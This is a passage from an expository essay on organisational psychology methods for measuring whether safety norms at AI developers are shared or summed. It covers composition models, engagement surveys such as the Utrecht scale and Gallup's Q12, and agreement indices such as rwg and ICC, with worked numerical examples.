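In a dispersion model, the differences among members are the team score, whereas in both consensus models they are an obstacle to calculating one. Chan's example is climate strength, the degree to which members agree in their perceptions of the climate. A team can have a strong climate and a low commitment to safety, for instance if everyone on a launch team agrees that speed comes first. A researcher therefore has to explain why agreement itself should matter. She might propose that the average level of commitment predicts conduct better in teams whose members agree about it.

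Before treating the spread of answers as a property of the team, the researcher should check whether the answers form separate clusters. Chan thinks that skipping this check has led researchers to confuse low agreement, where the members have no common view, with high disagreement, where the team contains subgroups that each have their own.

The table shows two invented teams of fifteen that rated the item "This team would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test" from 1 to 5.

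| | Answered 1 | Answered 2 | Answered 3 | Answered 4 | Answered 5 | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Team D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Teams C and D have the same mean and variance, but their situations are quite different. In Team C, the answers are spread evenly, and we can't predict one member's answer from another's. Team D has two groups, and everyone within each group gave the same answer. Suppose that the ten who answered 4 build the model and the five who answered 1 test it. The testers may well know more about which tests the team skips, and if so, the average of 3 hides the most important fact in the survey.

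Chan recommends plotting the answers and checking whether the clusters match some existing division, such as department. If they do, it may make more sense to study the departments separately. Kozlowski and Klein treat such clusters as a configural property, and observe that they generally make the variance larger than random answering would. The variance isn't always larger, though. Team D's variance is 2, which is also the expected variance of random answers on a five-point scale.

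One could go further and define the groups by their answers. Joyce and Slocum proposed combining individual perceptions on the basis of agreement, and called the results "collective climates". They report that these climates were internally consistent, distinguishable from one another and predictably related to relevant criteria. *Collective climates* (1996), a later test of the idea, notes that averages conceal wide variation in individual perceptions, but also that critics doubt whether clusters of people with similar views are meaningful social groups. This doubt is serious for safety norms, because two engineers who give the same answers but never work together have no opportunity to hold each other to a rule.

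*Dispersion-Composition Models in Multilevel Research* (Cole, Bedeian and colleagues, 2010) also explains a technical problem with measures of spread, which is that they depend on the average. On a scale from 1 to 5, a team can average 5 only if everyone answers 5, and 1 only if everyone answers 1, so the spread at either extreme must be zero. Averages near the middle leave room for a lot of spread. A researcher who finds that agreement predicts safe conduct may therefore be seeing the effect of a high average, and should control for the average before drawing conclusions. If nearly everyone at an AI developer gave top marks to statements about safety, spread would differ little between teams, leaving little to study.

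The spread of answers may also differ between teams for reasons unrelated to how much their members agree. Chan points out that people from different groups may use a rating scale differently or take the same item to mean different things. At an AI developer, one team could take "safety" to mean preventing offensive outputs, while another takes it to mean preventing a model from escaping human control. Comparing their spreads would then be meaningless, even if both teams answered carefully.

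Researchers often exclude teams whose agreement falls below some threshold. Cole and colleagues advise against this because it reduces statistical power and limits published findings mostly to teams that agree. They also argue that a low agreement score does not show that a team lacks a group-level property. In a study of AI developers, excluding low-agreement teams could remove the ones where testers and builders see the situation differently.

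### Change over time

Additive, consensus and dispersion models describe a team's state at a given time. A process model describes how a team changes, by analogy with how an individual changes.

Chan's example concerns safety climate. An individual starts with separate beliefs about various safety practices. A new engineer, for example, might have unconnected views about unfinished tests, incident reports and what her manager rewards. Gradually these beliefs become related, until she has a single overall belief about how much safety matters in the organisation. At the organisational level, members start with little agreement and gradually come to share a perception. Agreement among members plays the same role in this process as correlation among one person's beliefs does in the individual one.

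The researcher has to find a team-level counterpart for each important part of the individual process and for the relationships between the parts, because no formula converts the individual process into the collective one. The researcher then has to test whether the concepts behave as the theory predicts at both levels. For a launch team, this would mean surveying the members repeatedly from the time the team formed. The surveys would show how the team's safety commitment developed, and might show whether agreement grew after a particular event, such as the first time someone stopped a launch.

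Chan admits that this model needs further development, particularly on how to separate what the two processes share from what is specific to each level. Kozlowski and Klein object to treating process as a separate category. In their view, some process produces every kind of team property that originates in individuals, so a researcher who uses a consensus or dispersion model should also explain how the agreement or differences arose.

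### More than two options

Each of Chan's models would provide a different kind of information about Teams A and B. On the "I" item, the two teams would have the same additive score and the same direct consensus score, and both would have a dispersion score of zero. Team A would score higher on a referent-shift item. A process model could add how A's norm formed, if someone had surveyed the members while it was forming.

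Deciding whether a safety norm is "shared or summed" therefore means choosing among at least five models, not two. An average can summarise individuals or, for Glick, estimate something that belongs to the organisation. Agreement can concern what members want or what they believe about each other. Chan does not claim his list is exhaustive, and he limits it to properties whose value no single member determines. It therefore leaves out a team that stops unsafe launches only because one reviewer always refuses to approve them.

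## What engagement and satisfaction measure

To test whether a team's conduct depends on the sum of its members' motivation, researchers need a way to measure motivation. Any question that people answer about themselves would fit Chan's additive model, but researchers mostly use a few standard questionnaires about work engagement and job satisfaction. These questionnaires supply much of the evidence that average motivation predicts how well a group performs.

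### Questions about the respondent

The Utrecht Work Engagement Scale divides engagement into vigour, dedication and absorption. *Happy-Productive Teams and Work Units*, a review of research on well-being and performance in teams, credits the scale with much of the success of the European approach to engagement, which now dominates the field. The short version has nine statements, three for each part. These are examples:

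- Vigour (energy and perseverance): "At my work, I feel bursting with energy."
- Dedication (enthusiasm and pride): "I am enthusiastic about my job."
- Absorption (being so immersed that time flies): "I feel happy when I am working intensely."

Respondents report how often each statement is true of them. In *Team behaviors as antecedents for team members' work engagement*, a study of health care teams, the seven options ran from "never" to "daily". A person's score is the mean of their nine answers.

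Some job satisfaction scales consist of one general question. Others, such as the Job Descriptive Index, cover pay, promotion, supervision, coworkers and the work itself separately, which can show that someone likes the work but resents the pay. Satisfaction and engagement overlap, but a person can be content in an undemanding job, or absorbed in research at a company she plans to leave. *Role based engagement scale development and validation* describes earlier research in which engagement was distinguishable from job satisfaction and predicted performance even after accounting for satisfaction.

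In the Q12, a survey that the polling and consulting company Gallup sells to employers, employees rate twelve statements from 1 to 5. Gallup calls it a measure of engagement, but few of the statements describe energy or absorption. Most concern conditions at work, such as whether employees have the equipment they need, whether anyone has praised them in the past week and whether their opinions seem to count. Gallup explains in *The Relationship Between Engagement at Work and Organizational Outcomes* that it chose these topics because managers can change them, and that they are causes of engagement. A separate question measures employees' satisfaction with the company as a place to work.

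Critics cited in *Happy-Productive Teams and Work Units* object that Gallup's approach measures satisfaction together with engagement, or instead of it. Gallup reports that the average of the twelve items in its Q12 survey correlates at 0.91 with the average of the additional items in longer surveys, which cover all known aspects of both satisfaction and engagement. This is good evidence that the Q12 efficiently summarizes how people feel about their jobs. It doesn't show that the Q12 distinguishes engagement from satisfaction, and if anything it supports the critics.

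### What an average leaves out

Suppose a launch team averages 6 out of 7 on the Utrecht scale. Its members are typically energetic, enthusiastic and immersed in their work, but the score doesn't measure what they are working on. An engineer who spends a month looking for ways a model could be misused and one who spends the same month getting it to market could honestly give identical answers.

A researcher can partly solve this problem by specifying what the motivation is directed at. *Antecedents of organizational engagement* used statements such as "Being a member of this organization is exhilarating for me", which are about belonging to the organisation rather than the job. Similarly, a researcher at an AI developer could write "I get absorbed in working out how a model might cause harm." The average would then concern safety, but it would still only summarise individual motivation. Teams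 A and B, which differ only in what their members expect of one another, could get the same score.

The first statement in the Q12, "I know what is expected of me at work," measures how clear expectations are, not what they are or whose they are. A member of Team A would presumably agree with it, since she knows that her colleagues expect her to stop a launch if a test is unfinished. So would a member of a team that expects everyone to meet the launch date whatever happens, so agreement doesn't show that a team shares a safety norm.

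Another Q12 statement is about fellow employees' commitment to quality work, so it has the team-level wording of a referent-shift item. It would still be a poor measure of a safety norm, because an engineer might agree with it on the basis of her colleagues' fast, reliable code even if they routinely skip safety tests.

### The case for adding up

Average individual motivation can be the right measure for a researcher to use. Suppose ten engineers each read a separate batch of test transcripts, and more engaged engineers spot a larger share of the dangerous answers. The team's total is the sum of what its members find, and nobody's contribution depends on what she expects of the others. Five enthusiastic readers and five bored ones may find as many dangerous answers as ten moderately interested readers. A researcher who excluded this team because its members reported different levels of engagement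 would lose useful information.

*Workforce engagement* (Schneider, Yost and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to whole companies. It defines a workforce's engagement as the aggregate of individual employees' experiences. Its questions about the individual are therefore consistent with the 1975 advice of its first author, Benjamin Schneider, that a survey's wording should match the level it measures. In a sample of up to 102 publicly traded American companies, higher average engagement predicted a higher return on assets and net margin one and two years later. It also predicted customer satisfaction and corporate reputation, but not Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets.

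This study improves on many others on the subject because it covered companies from different industries and measured engagement before the outcomes. However, engagement correlated most strongly with the company's organisational practices, which the researchers measured using a different part of the employee sample. So even if average motivation predicts a company's results, the company may have produced much of that motivation.

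Members of the same team can also differ in how engaged they are. *Examining the Inverted U-Shaped Relationship Between Benevolent Leadership and Employees' Work Initiative* reports average within-team agreement (rwg) of 0.65 on work engagement, where 1 would mean that everyone on a team gave the same answers. The researchers judged this too low to justify a team score and treated engagement as a property of individuals. The low agreement would be a problem for a claim that these teams shared a level of engagement, but not for adding up their members' motivation.

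### The Gallup data

The largest body of evidence for averages comes from the Q12. *Business-Unit-Level Relationship Between Employee Satisfaction, Employee Engagement, and Business Outcomes* (Harter, Schmidt and Hayes, 2002) combined data from 7,939 business units in 36 companies. Units with higher average scores tended to have more satisfied customers, higher productivity and profit, lower staff turnover and fewer accidents. *Happy-Productive Teams and Work Units* reports a correlation of 0.42 between average scores and a composite of such outcomes, after statistical corrections.

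Gallup has since repeated the analysis with far more data. The eleventh edition covers 183,806 business and work units in 347 organisations, with about 3.35 million employees. Engagement's correlation with composite performance is 0.49. This figure estimates what the correlation across companies would be if both were measured without error, so the correlation in the raw data is lower. Even at 0.49, engagement would account for only about a quarter of the variation in performance (0.49 squared is 0.24).

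The safety results come from the 62 organisations that supplied records such as lost working days, compensation claims and numbers of incidents. Gallup compared the quarter of units with the highest engagement to the quarter with the lowest, and found a median of 63% fewer safety incidents in the most engaged quarter. Ten health care organisations also provided data on harm to patients, including falls, infections and deaths, which was 58% lower in the most engaged quarter. The patient results may be more relevant to AI developers, since an unsafe model mostly endangers people outside the company. But they are less consistent, because the strength of the relationship varied considerably between organisations.

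Gallup has a commercial interest in these findings, and the data come from its own clients. Harter co-wrote the 2002 article and the first ten editions of the company's meta-analysis. Gallup argues that publication bias is impossible because it included all its available studies, published or not. That deals with the risk that researchers publish only their successes, but the clients are still not a random sample of employers, and outsiders cannot easily check proprietary data.

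The figures also don't establish what causes the outcomes, as Gallup acknowledges. For 51% of the organisations, Gallup had data in which the survey came before the outcomes, which makes it less likely that good results put employees in a good mood. But a competent manager might both raise engagement and prevent accidents. The Q12 makes this problem worse because one of its statements is about having the right materials and equipment. Workers in a warehouse with well-maintained forklifts should rate that statement higher and have fewer accidents, even if they are no more motivated than workers elsewhere.

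Rob Briner, a professor of organisational psychology, considers the statistical link between engagement and performance far from strong, according to an article by the CIPD, a British professional body for human resources. He points out that some people hate their jobs and perform well. A correlation of 0.49 allows for many such exceptions, but they are a reason not to infer how a particular team will behave from its engagement score.

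The main difficulty in applying Gallup's results to safety norms is that the Q12 items, by Gallup's description, measure employees' perceptions of how well their unit manages people. These perceptions are closer to climate than to private motives. The accident figures therefore support the claim that averaged individual answers can predict safety, but they are weaker evidence that averaged individual *motivation* can.

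### Engagement as a property of the team

Some researchers treat engagement as a shared property of teams, like norms and climate, although it might seem to belong only to individuals. Members of a team can see whether their colleagues are working hard, and may catch their enthusiasm or boredom. On this view, a team can develop a common level of energy much as it develops a common view of its manager.

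The Team Work Engagement Scale rewords the Utrecht scale's statements to be about "we". *Development of the Referee Shared Mental Models Measure (RSMMM)*, which used the team scale with sports referees, gives several examples. The table shows one of them next to its individual version, along with the safety items from earlier.

| Subject | About the respondent | About the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
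| Engagement | "I am enthusiastic about my job." | "We are enthusiastic about our job." |
| Safety commitment | "I would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test." | "This team would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test." |

*Team work engagement* (2012) bases the concept on members' shared perception of how engaged their team is. This makes agreement part of the definition, as it is in a referent-shift consensus model. (Wallace (2016), in *Change the Referent*, describes direct consensus and referent shift as the most commonly used composition models in research on groups.)

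*Teams make it work* (Torrente, 2012) tested whether engaged teams perform better, using data from 533 employees in 62 teams at 13 organisations. Employees reported their team's engagement and social resources (a supportive climate, coordination and teamwork), and supervisors rated its performance. Teams with more social resources were more engaged, and more engaged teams got better ratings. The statistical model was consistent with engagement linking resources to performance. Because supervisors rated performance, employees in a good mood could not raise their team's scores for both engagement and performance, but supervisors may also rate visibly energetic teams too generously.

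Whole organisations may also be engaged in this sense. In *Collective Organizational Engagement*, Barrick, Thurgood and colleagues (2015) define collective engagement as a perception that the organisation's members as a whole are physically, cognitively and emotionally invested in their work. They studied 83 credit unions (financial cooperatives owned by their customers). Collective engagement was higher in those with motivating jobs, certain personnel practices, and a chief executive with an inspiring leadership style. It statistically accounted for the link between these features and the firm's performance. The features were more strongly related to engagement where top managers put the firm's strategy into practice and monitored its progress.

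*How CEO Workaholism Influences Firm Performance*, a later study, used the five-item scale from this research with 676 senior managers at Chinese state-owned enterprises. One item was "my coworkers and I tend to be highly focused when doing our jobs." A focused manager with unfocused coworkers has to decide whether to answer for herself or for them. Agreement within the management teams was still high, with an average rwg of 0.88. About 16% of the variation in answers was between teams, and the reliability of the team averages was modest, at 0.52.

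This 0.88 is higher than the 0.65 for individual engagement, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that asking about the team produces agreement. In the Chinese management study, for example, the chief executives nominated the managers who took part and may have chosen people who thought alike.

Li, Cao and Sun (2026), in *Can participative leadership and LMX congruence promote collective organizational engagement?*, state that collective engagement is more than the sum of individual engagement. They argue that it arises from interaction, shared experience and the spread of emotions between colleagues. Their data are weak evidence for this, because they had 243 respondents across 54 organisations, an average of fewer than five each, and so few people may not know whether their whole company is engaged.

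*How Collective Engagement Creates Competitive Advantage for Organizations* (Eldor, 2020) provides more persuasive evidence that collective engagement is distinct. Eldor studied 198 retail branches at three points in time, using data from employees, managers, clients, secret shoppers and the chain's headquarters. Branches with a strong shared vision provided better service, and collective engagement explained this connection, while employees' commitment and involvement did not. But commitment and involvement are different attitudes from engagement. To show that collective engagement adds something to the sum of individual engagement, a researcher would have to measure both in the same branches and compare how well each predicts service.

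Researchers sometimes do the opposite and build a "climate" from private feelings. *Buffering the Breach*, a study of how employees react when an employer breaks its promises, asked respondents to rate statements such as "This organization has a great deal of personal meaning for me." It then combined the answers within each unit by direct consensus and called the result a commitment climate. Despite the name, these statements are about the respondent, unlike those used to measure team work engagement, which are about the team.

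Researchers can therefore study either safety or engagement as a summed property, by adding up what people report about themselves, or as a shared one, by asking what they jointly believe about their team. Engagement can also be the subject of a norm. "We are enthusiastic about our job" only describes a team, but "On this team, we expect people to work through the weekend before a launch" would be a norm about effort that could be dangerous.

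### Why engagement need not favour safety

An engineer absorbed in shipping a model has a reason to resent a safety test, because it interrupts her work. If her team rewards early launches, more energy and dedication may just help her launch earlier. The same qualities in an engineer whose job is to find dangerous behaviour could lead her to run tests that nobody asked for. By this reasoning, engagement would strengthen whatever a team already encourages, so its effect on safety would depend on the team's norms.

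In Gallup's data, more engaged units had fewer accidents and were more productive, which counts against a pessimistic version of this argument, that engaged employees generally get more done by taking more risks. But accident records can miss shortcuts, because a team can skip tests many times before anything goes wrong. At an AI developer, the harm might also appear months later and somewhere else, where nobody would record it against the team.

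People can also do wrong out of loyalty. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied unethical acts that employees commit to benefit their employer, which they call unethical pro-organisational behaviour. Respondents rated their willingness to do things such as misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good, or withhold negative information about its products from customers. At an AI developer, leaving a worrying test result out of a public report would be an example.

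In two field studies, employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to engage in misconduct only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. Predicting that willingness therefore required knowing what employees thought they owed the organisation, as well as how loyal they were. The studies measured willingness, not actual misconduct. Identification with an employer also differs from engagement in one's work, since an engineer can love her research and feel nothing for the company. The findings are more relevant to measures of engagement with the organisation itself, such as the statement about how exhilarating it is to be a member.

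The Q12 engagement survey includes a statement about whether the company's mission makes employees feel their jobs are important. Responses to it can be hard to interpret at an AI developer. Two engineers might both give it the top score because they believe the company exists to make AI safe, yet one might stop a launch for the sake of that mission while the other might overlook an unfinished test because she thinks a less careful rival will otherwise launch first.

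## How agreement within a team is calculated

Consensus models require a measure of how much a team's members agree, and organisational psychologists usually report three. The index rwg describes agreement within one team, but a high value can mean very little on its own. ICC(1) and ICC(2) compare the variation within teams with the variation between them.

### One team and one question

O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, describes rwg as arguably the most widely used index of agreement. Its formula for a single survey item is

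rwg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the members' answers. To find it, one adds up the squared distances of the answers from the team's mean and divides by the number of members minus one. The other term, σ², is the variance of random answers. If people choosing at random are equally likely to pick any point on a scale with A points, then

σ² = (A² − 1)/12

On a five-point scale, the variance expected from random answers, with each option equally likely, is (25 − 1)/12 = 2. An rwg of 1 means that all members gave the same answer, and 0 means that their answers varied as much as random ones.

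Suppose two launch teams of five rate the statement "On this team, we expect whoever finds a safety test unfinished to stop the launch" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Team E's members answer 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4, and Team F's answer 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1. Both teams have a mean of 4.2.

- Team E: four answers are 0.2 from the mean and one is 0.8 from it. The squared distances add up to 0.8, so s² = 0.8/4 = 0.2 and rwg = 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.90.
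- Team F: four answers are 0.8 from the mean and one is 3.2 from it. The squared distances add up to 12.8, so s² = 12.8/4 = 3.2 and rwg = 1 − 3.2/2 = −0.60.

Researchers usually reset negative values to 0. Lawrence James and his coauthors, who introduced the index in 1984, put such values down to sampling error. O'Neill thinks that resetting them can throw away useful information, because a negative value suggests that the answers cluster near opposite ends of the scale. Four members of Team F are certain that the team has the norm and one is certain that it doesn't. A score of 0 would make this look like general confusion. (If the fifth member is the one who approves launches, her answer may matter more than the other four.)

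Other indices handle Team F differently. One variant of rwg, called rwg*, can replace the variance of random answers with the largest variance the scale allows, which occurs when half the members answer 1 and half answer 5. On a five-point scale that is 4, so the index can't fall below 0. Another index, awg, uses the largest variance possible *given the team's mean*. With M for the mean, H and L for the highest and lowest points on the scale, and k for the number of members, this is

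[(H + L)M − M² − HL] × k/(k − 1)

For a team of five with a mean of 4.2 on a 1-to-5 scale, the maximum possible variance is (25.2 − 17.64 − 5) × 5/4 = 3.2, so awg = 1 − 2s²/3.2, where s² is the variance of the team's answers. The average deviation is simpler because it is the average distance of the answers from the mean, with no comparison to random answers.

| Index | Team E | Team F | Value for identical answers |
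| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rwg | 0.90 | −0.60 (usually reset to 0) | 1 |
| rwg*, using the largest variance on the scale | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1 |
| awg | 0.88 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Average deviation | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0 |

The awg of −1 shows that Team F's members disagree as much as five people with a mean rating of 4.2 can. This index also corrects for how spread depends on the mean, which can matter considerably. In one study O'Neill cites, teams' rwg scores correlated at 0.63 with their mean ratings. He recommends reporting several indices, ideally of different types.

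### Longer questionnaires

Most safety surveys use several items to measure the same thing, and researchers then use a version of the index called rwg(j). With J for the number of items and s̄² for the average variance of the answers to them, the formula is

rwg(j) = J(1 − s̄²/σ²) / [J(1 − s̄²/σ²) + s̄²/σ²]

Suppose the answers on a five-point scale have an average variance of 1.5, which is three quarters of the variance of random answers. With one item, the index is 0.25. If the average variance stays the same, the index is 0.40 with two items, 0.63 with five and 0.77 with ten. The members agree no more about any item, but a researcher with ten items could report that the team had passed the customary threshold of 0.70. Readers who compare agreement between two safety surveys therefore need to know how many items each one had. O'Neill describes one remedy, which is to put the average variance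 into the single-item formula. The result is then 0.25 for any number of items.

### When everyone gives the approved answer

A safety survey can easily show agreement when the standard of comparison is that all answers are equally likely. Few employees of an AI developer would disagree with "This team takes safety seriously", even if they barely read the question. Their answers would cluster near the top of the scale for reasons unrelated to their team, which would raise rwg and so the measured agreement.

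For example, suppose that people who simply give the approved answer choose 3 one time in ten, 4 six times in ten and 5 three times in ten. Their answers have a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 0.36. Using 0.36 instead of 2 for σ² lowers Team E's rwg from 0.90 to 1 − 0.2/0.36 = 0.44, even though the team's answers are the same.

Nobody knows how people would answer a given question if they were only trying to look good. O'Neill notes that researchers often find it hard to defend any assumption other than that all answers are equally likely. They can at least show how much the assumption affects the result. *Explorative and Exploitative Learning in Teams* reports average rwg values between 0.82 and 0.88 assuming equal probabilities, recalculates them for two skewed distributions and a bell-shaped one, and treats the original values as an upper limit.

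Another method avoids guessing by using the survey's own data. The researcher repeatedly forms artificial groups by drawing respondents at random from different teams, and checks whether members of real teams agree more than members of artificial ones. If all the employees habitually give the approved answer, that will raise agreement in the artificial groups too. *Leader evaluation and team cohesiveness in the process of team development* used both approaches on ratings from 45 teams. With equal probabilities, the median rwg(j) was 0.985 and all the teams reached the desired range. With random groups, the median was 0.917 and five teams fell short.

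Neither method can directly detect insincere answers. Two teams with the same norms may give different answers if members of only one team feel free to answer honestly.

### Differences between teams

Whether real teams agree more than random groups depends on whether the teams differ from each other. ICC(1) and ICC(2) measure this. For teams of equal size, the formulas are

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW)

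ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

- k is the number of members in each team.
- MSW, the mean square within teams, is the average variance of the answers inside a team.
- MSB, the mean square between teams, is the variance of the team means multiplied by k.

ICC(1) estimates the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams. ICC(2) estimates how reliably the team means would distinguish teams if the researcher repeated the survey with similar respondents.

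Suppose that Team E belongs to a company with two other launch teams of five. The members of Team G answer 3, 3, 3, 4 and 3, and the members of Team H answer 2, 2, 2, 3 and 2. The means of the three teams are 4.2, 3.2 and 2.2, and the variance within each is 0.2, so MSW = 0.2. The variance of the three means is 1, so MSB = 5 × 1 = 5. Then

ICC(1) = (5 − 0.2) / (5 + 4 × 0.2) = 4.8/5.8 = 0.83

ICC(2) = (5 − 0.2) / 5 = 0.96

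About five sixths of the variation lies between the teams, and a researcher could rank them with confidence.

Now suppose that the members of Teams G and H had given exactly the same answers as the members of Team E. All three means would be 4.2, so MSB would be 0 and

ICC(1) = (0 − 0.2) / (0 + 4 × 0.2) = −0.25

ICC(2) is undefined here because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Sorting fifteen people into three teams at random would normally produce slightly different team averages, and ICC(1) would be about 0. An ICC(1) of −0.25, the lowest possible value for teams of five, means the team averages are more alike than chance would make them.

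Each of the three teams still has an rwg of 0.90. This agreement gives no evidence of a property that differs between teams, because any five of the fifteen people would probably agree about as much. The company might have a norm that all its teams share, but the fifteen could also be giving the answers they know they are supposed to give, or expressing an opinion common among engineers everywhere. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to survey other companies or observe what happens when a test is unfinished.

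Woehr, Loignon and colleagues (2015), in *Justifying Aggregation with Consensus-Based Constructs*, compared agreement statistics from published research with those from a large multinational sample of student teams and from "pseudo teams" assembled at random. They concluded that rwg values which researchers generally accept can reflect "pseudo-agreement", meaning agreement between people who were not rating the same thing. When ICCs are low, they say, it is hard to tell whether a high rwg reflects real agreement.

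A high ICC(2) also needs careful reading, because it depends on team size. Some algebra on the two formulas gives

ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

If ICC(1) is 0.25, ICC(2) is 0.63 for teams of five and 0.87 for teams of twenty. ICC(2) is higher for the larger teams because averaging more answers cancels out more of the individual differences, not because their members are more alike.

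### Values from published studies

Real teams rarely differ as clearly as E, G and H. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 370 construction workers in 79 teams at a Chinese company for *Safety-Specific Leadership, Goal Orientation, and Near-Miss Recognition*. They measured safety climate with three statements, such as "Safety is given a high priority by management". A quarter of the variation in the answers was between teams (ICC(1) = 0.25), and the median rwg was 0.88. If 0.88 is the multi-item version of the index, the single-item value is about 0.71.

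*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors* covers 3,654 employees of 546 Swedish pharmacies. The table compares these two studies with two others. *The Enactment of Knowledge Sharing*, by Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), covers psychological safety (the shared belief that one can take interpersonal risks on a team) at a Chinese logistics company. *The role of collective affective commitment* is about nurses' attachment to their wards.

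| What people rated | ICC(1) | ICC(2) | rwg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety climate, construction teams | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.88 (median) |
| Safety climate, pharmacies | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.88 (mean) |
| Job satisfaction, pharmacies | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.83 (mean) |
| Perceptions of management, pharmacies | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.70 (mean) |
| Psychological safety, logistics teams | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.97 (mean) |
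| Commitment to the ward, nurses | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.70 (mean) |

In every row, at least three quarters of the variation lies *within* teams, even where rwg is close to 1. Rwg measures agreement relative to random answering, so teammates can agree closely by this measure and still differ from each other nearly as much as they differ from workers on other teams.

The two kinds of index can also rank topics differently. Of the six scales in the pharmacy survey, safety climate had the highest rwg but the second-lowest ICC(1). Perceptions of management had the highest ICC(1) and the second-lowest rwg. This may be because almost everyone in a pharmacy agrees that safety matters, whereas managers differ from one pharmacy to the next.

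The job satisfaction figures suggest that a high ICC is not enough to identify a shared property. Satisfaction is a personal attitude, but it varied more between pharmacies than safety climate did. The construction study gives an even clearer example. Workers read about a colleague who broke the rules by holding nails in his mouth, then fell but was not hurt. They judged his competence and whether the company should fire him. The ICC(1) for these individual judgements was 0.42, compared with 0.25 for safety climate.

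A high ICC(1) is therefore evidence that teams differ, but they may differ only in their managers or the kind of people they hire. It doesn't show that the difference lies in what members expect of one another, so someone who thinks safety norms are sums of individual motivation can accept every number in the table.

All these indices need answers from several members of each team. In *Measuring AI Leadership*, Akben and Coyne (2026) developed a questionnaire on how leaders behave in organisations that work with AI, including whether leaders enforce ethical boundaries when doing so has drawbacks and support dissent about AI output. They tested its final scales on 601 individual leaders. Data from individual leaders can show whether the questions measure distinct kinds of behaviour, but researchers would have to ask a team's members to find out whether they agree that their leader supports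 dissent.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many researchers average a team's answers if the agreement index rwg is at least 0.70. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, tried to find the source of this threshold. They searched 11 journals for articles from 2000 to 2004 that cited the 1984 paper introducing the index. Twelve of these articles explicitly credited the threshold to that paper, which does not mention it.

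Lance and colleagues traced the 0.70 threshold to two sources. In a telephone call in February 1987, James suggested it to Jennifer George, who reported his suggestion in an article three years later. James also used 0.70 in his examples in a 1988 book chapter, but Lance and colleagues could not find any citations of the chapter. They call the threshold arbitrary and its theoretical justification weak.

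The 0.70 threshold probably seemed natural because it was already customary for test reliability, and researchers at first mistook rwg for a kind of reliability. But reliability measures consistency rather than agreement. If one engineer always rates her team's practices two points lower than her colleague does, their ratings are perfectly consistent even though they never agree.

LeBreton and Senter's *Answers to 20 questions about interrater reliability and interrater agreement* (2008) gives a finer scale. As O'Neill reports it, values up to 0.30 indicate a lack of agreement, 0.31 to 0.50 weak agreement, 0.51 to 0.70 moderate, 0.71 to 0.90 strong and above 0.90 very strong. LeBreton and Senter also recommended stricter standards where the result will seriously affect people, which would presumably include an audit that might determine whether a developer can release a model.

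LeBreton and Senter proposed the same bands for every form of rwg, so researchers may be tempted to report whichever form shows the most agreement. Team E's agreement is strong (0.90) if the comparison assumes that all answers are equally likely, but weak (0.44) if it assumes that people lean towards the approved answer. LeBreton and Senter recognised this problem and still asked researchers to choose the comparison on theoretical grounds.

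The cut-offs for ICCs vary so much that a researcher could justify almost any decision by choosing among them. *From intention to perception* treats an ICC(1) above 0.05 as sufficient, *Linking Colleague Support to Employees' Promotive Voice* requires more than 0.12, *How Psychological Safety Affects Team Performance* gives 0.20 as the usual threshold, and *How consumer group communication influences brand memory during product injury crises* uses 0.50. The pharmacies' ICC for safety climate, 0.15, would meet the first two cut-offs but not the others.

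Researchers also make exceptions. Qian and colleagues averaged their teams' answers although ICC(2) was below 0.70, arguing that psychological safety is in theory a property of groups. This may be a good reason, but it means they relied on theory rather than the cut-off. *Teams in Transition* accepts ICC(1) values below 0.10 for one scale, partly because 22.4% of values in earlier research were equally low. Such values are therefore not unusual, but they may still be too low for a particular purpose.

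Some evidence favours giving ICCs more weight than rwg. Woehr and colleagues' results supported the existing cut-offs for ICCs but did not unconditionally support those for rwg. In the simulations in *On the usefulness of the ICC(1) and R WG index*, ICC(1) affected statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, but average rwg did not. This makes sense because a study can't relate safety norms to conduct across teams if the teams' scores hardly differ.

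Significance tests offer a less arbitrary standard, but they show only whether the agreement exceeds chance. They also work poorly for small teams. According to O'Neill, with three to five raters rwg(j) must reach at least about 0.75 before a researcher can rule out chance, so a team of four could agree quite well and still fail. A very large group could pass even if its agreement were too low to matter in practice. He advises researchers to weigh several indices together with other evidence about data quality, and not to treat any one threshold as decisive.

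### Members as raters or as sources

An agreement cut-off can't be used to determine whether members' answers measure a property of the team or are the components of the team's score. These two possibilities call for different statistical models.

If members are raters, as Glick held for organisational climate, each answer is the team's true value plus an individual error. The members are interchangeable, so five other people who knew the team equally well should give about the same average. ICC(2) indicates how much error remains in that average.

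If members are sources, the team's value is the average of its members' values, as in Chan's additive model, so replacing an engineer changes the value itself. If every member has answered accurately, the average has no sampling error.

Suppose a researcher finds that teams scoring one point higher on a safety scale complete 6 percentage points more of their tests, and the scale's ICC(2) is 0.59, as in the construction study. If members are raters, errors in the team averages make the relationship look weaker than it is. In a simple regression on team averages, the expected slope is the true slope multiplied by ICC(2), so the true difference is about 6/0.59, or 10 percentage points. If members are sources and all of them answered, 6 is the right figure, and dividing it by ICC(2) exaggerates the effect.

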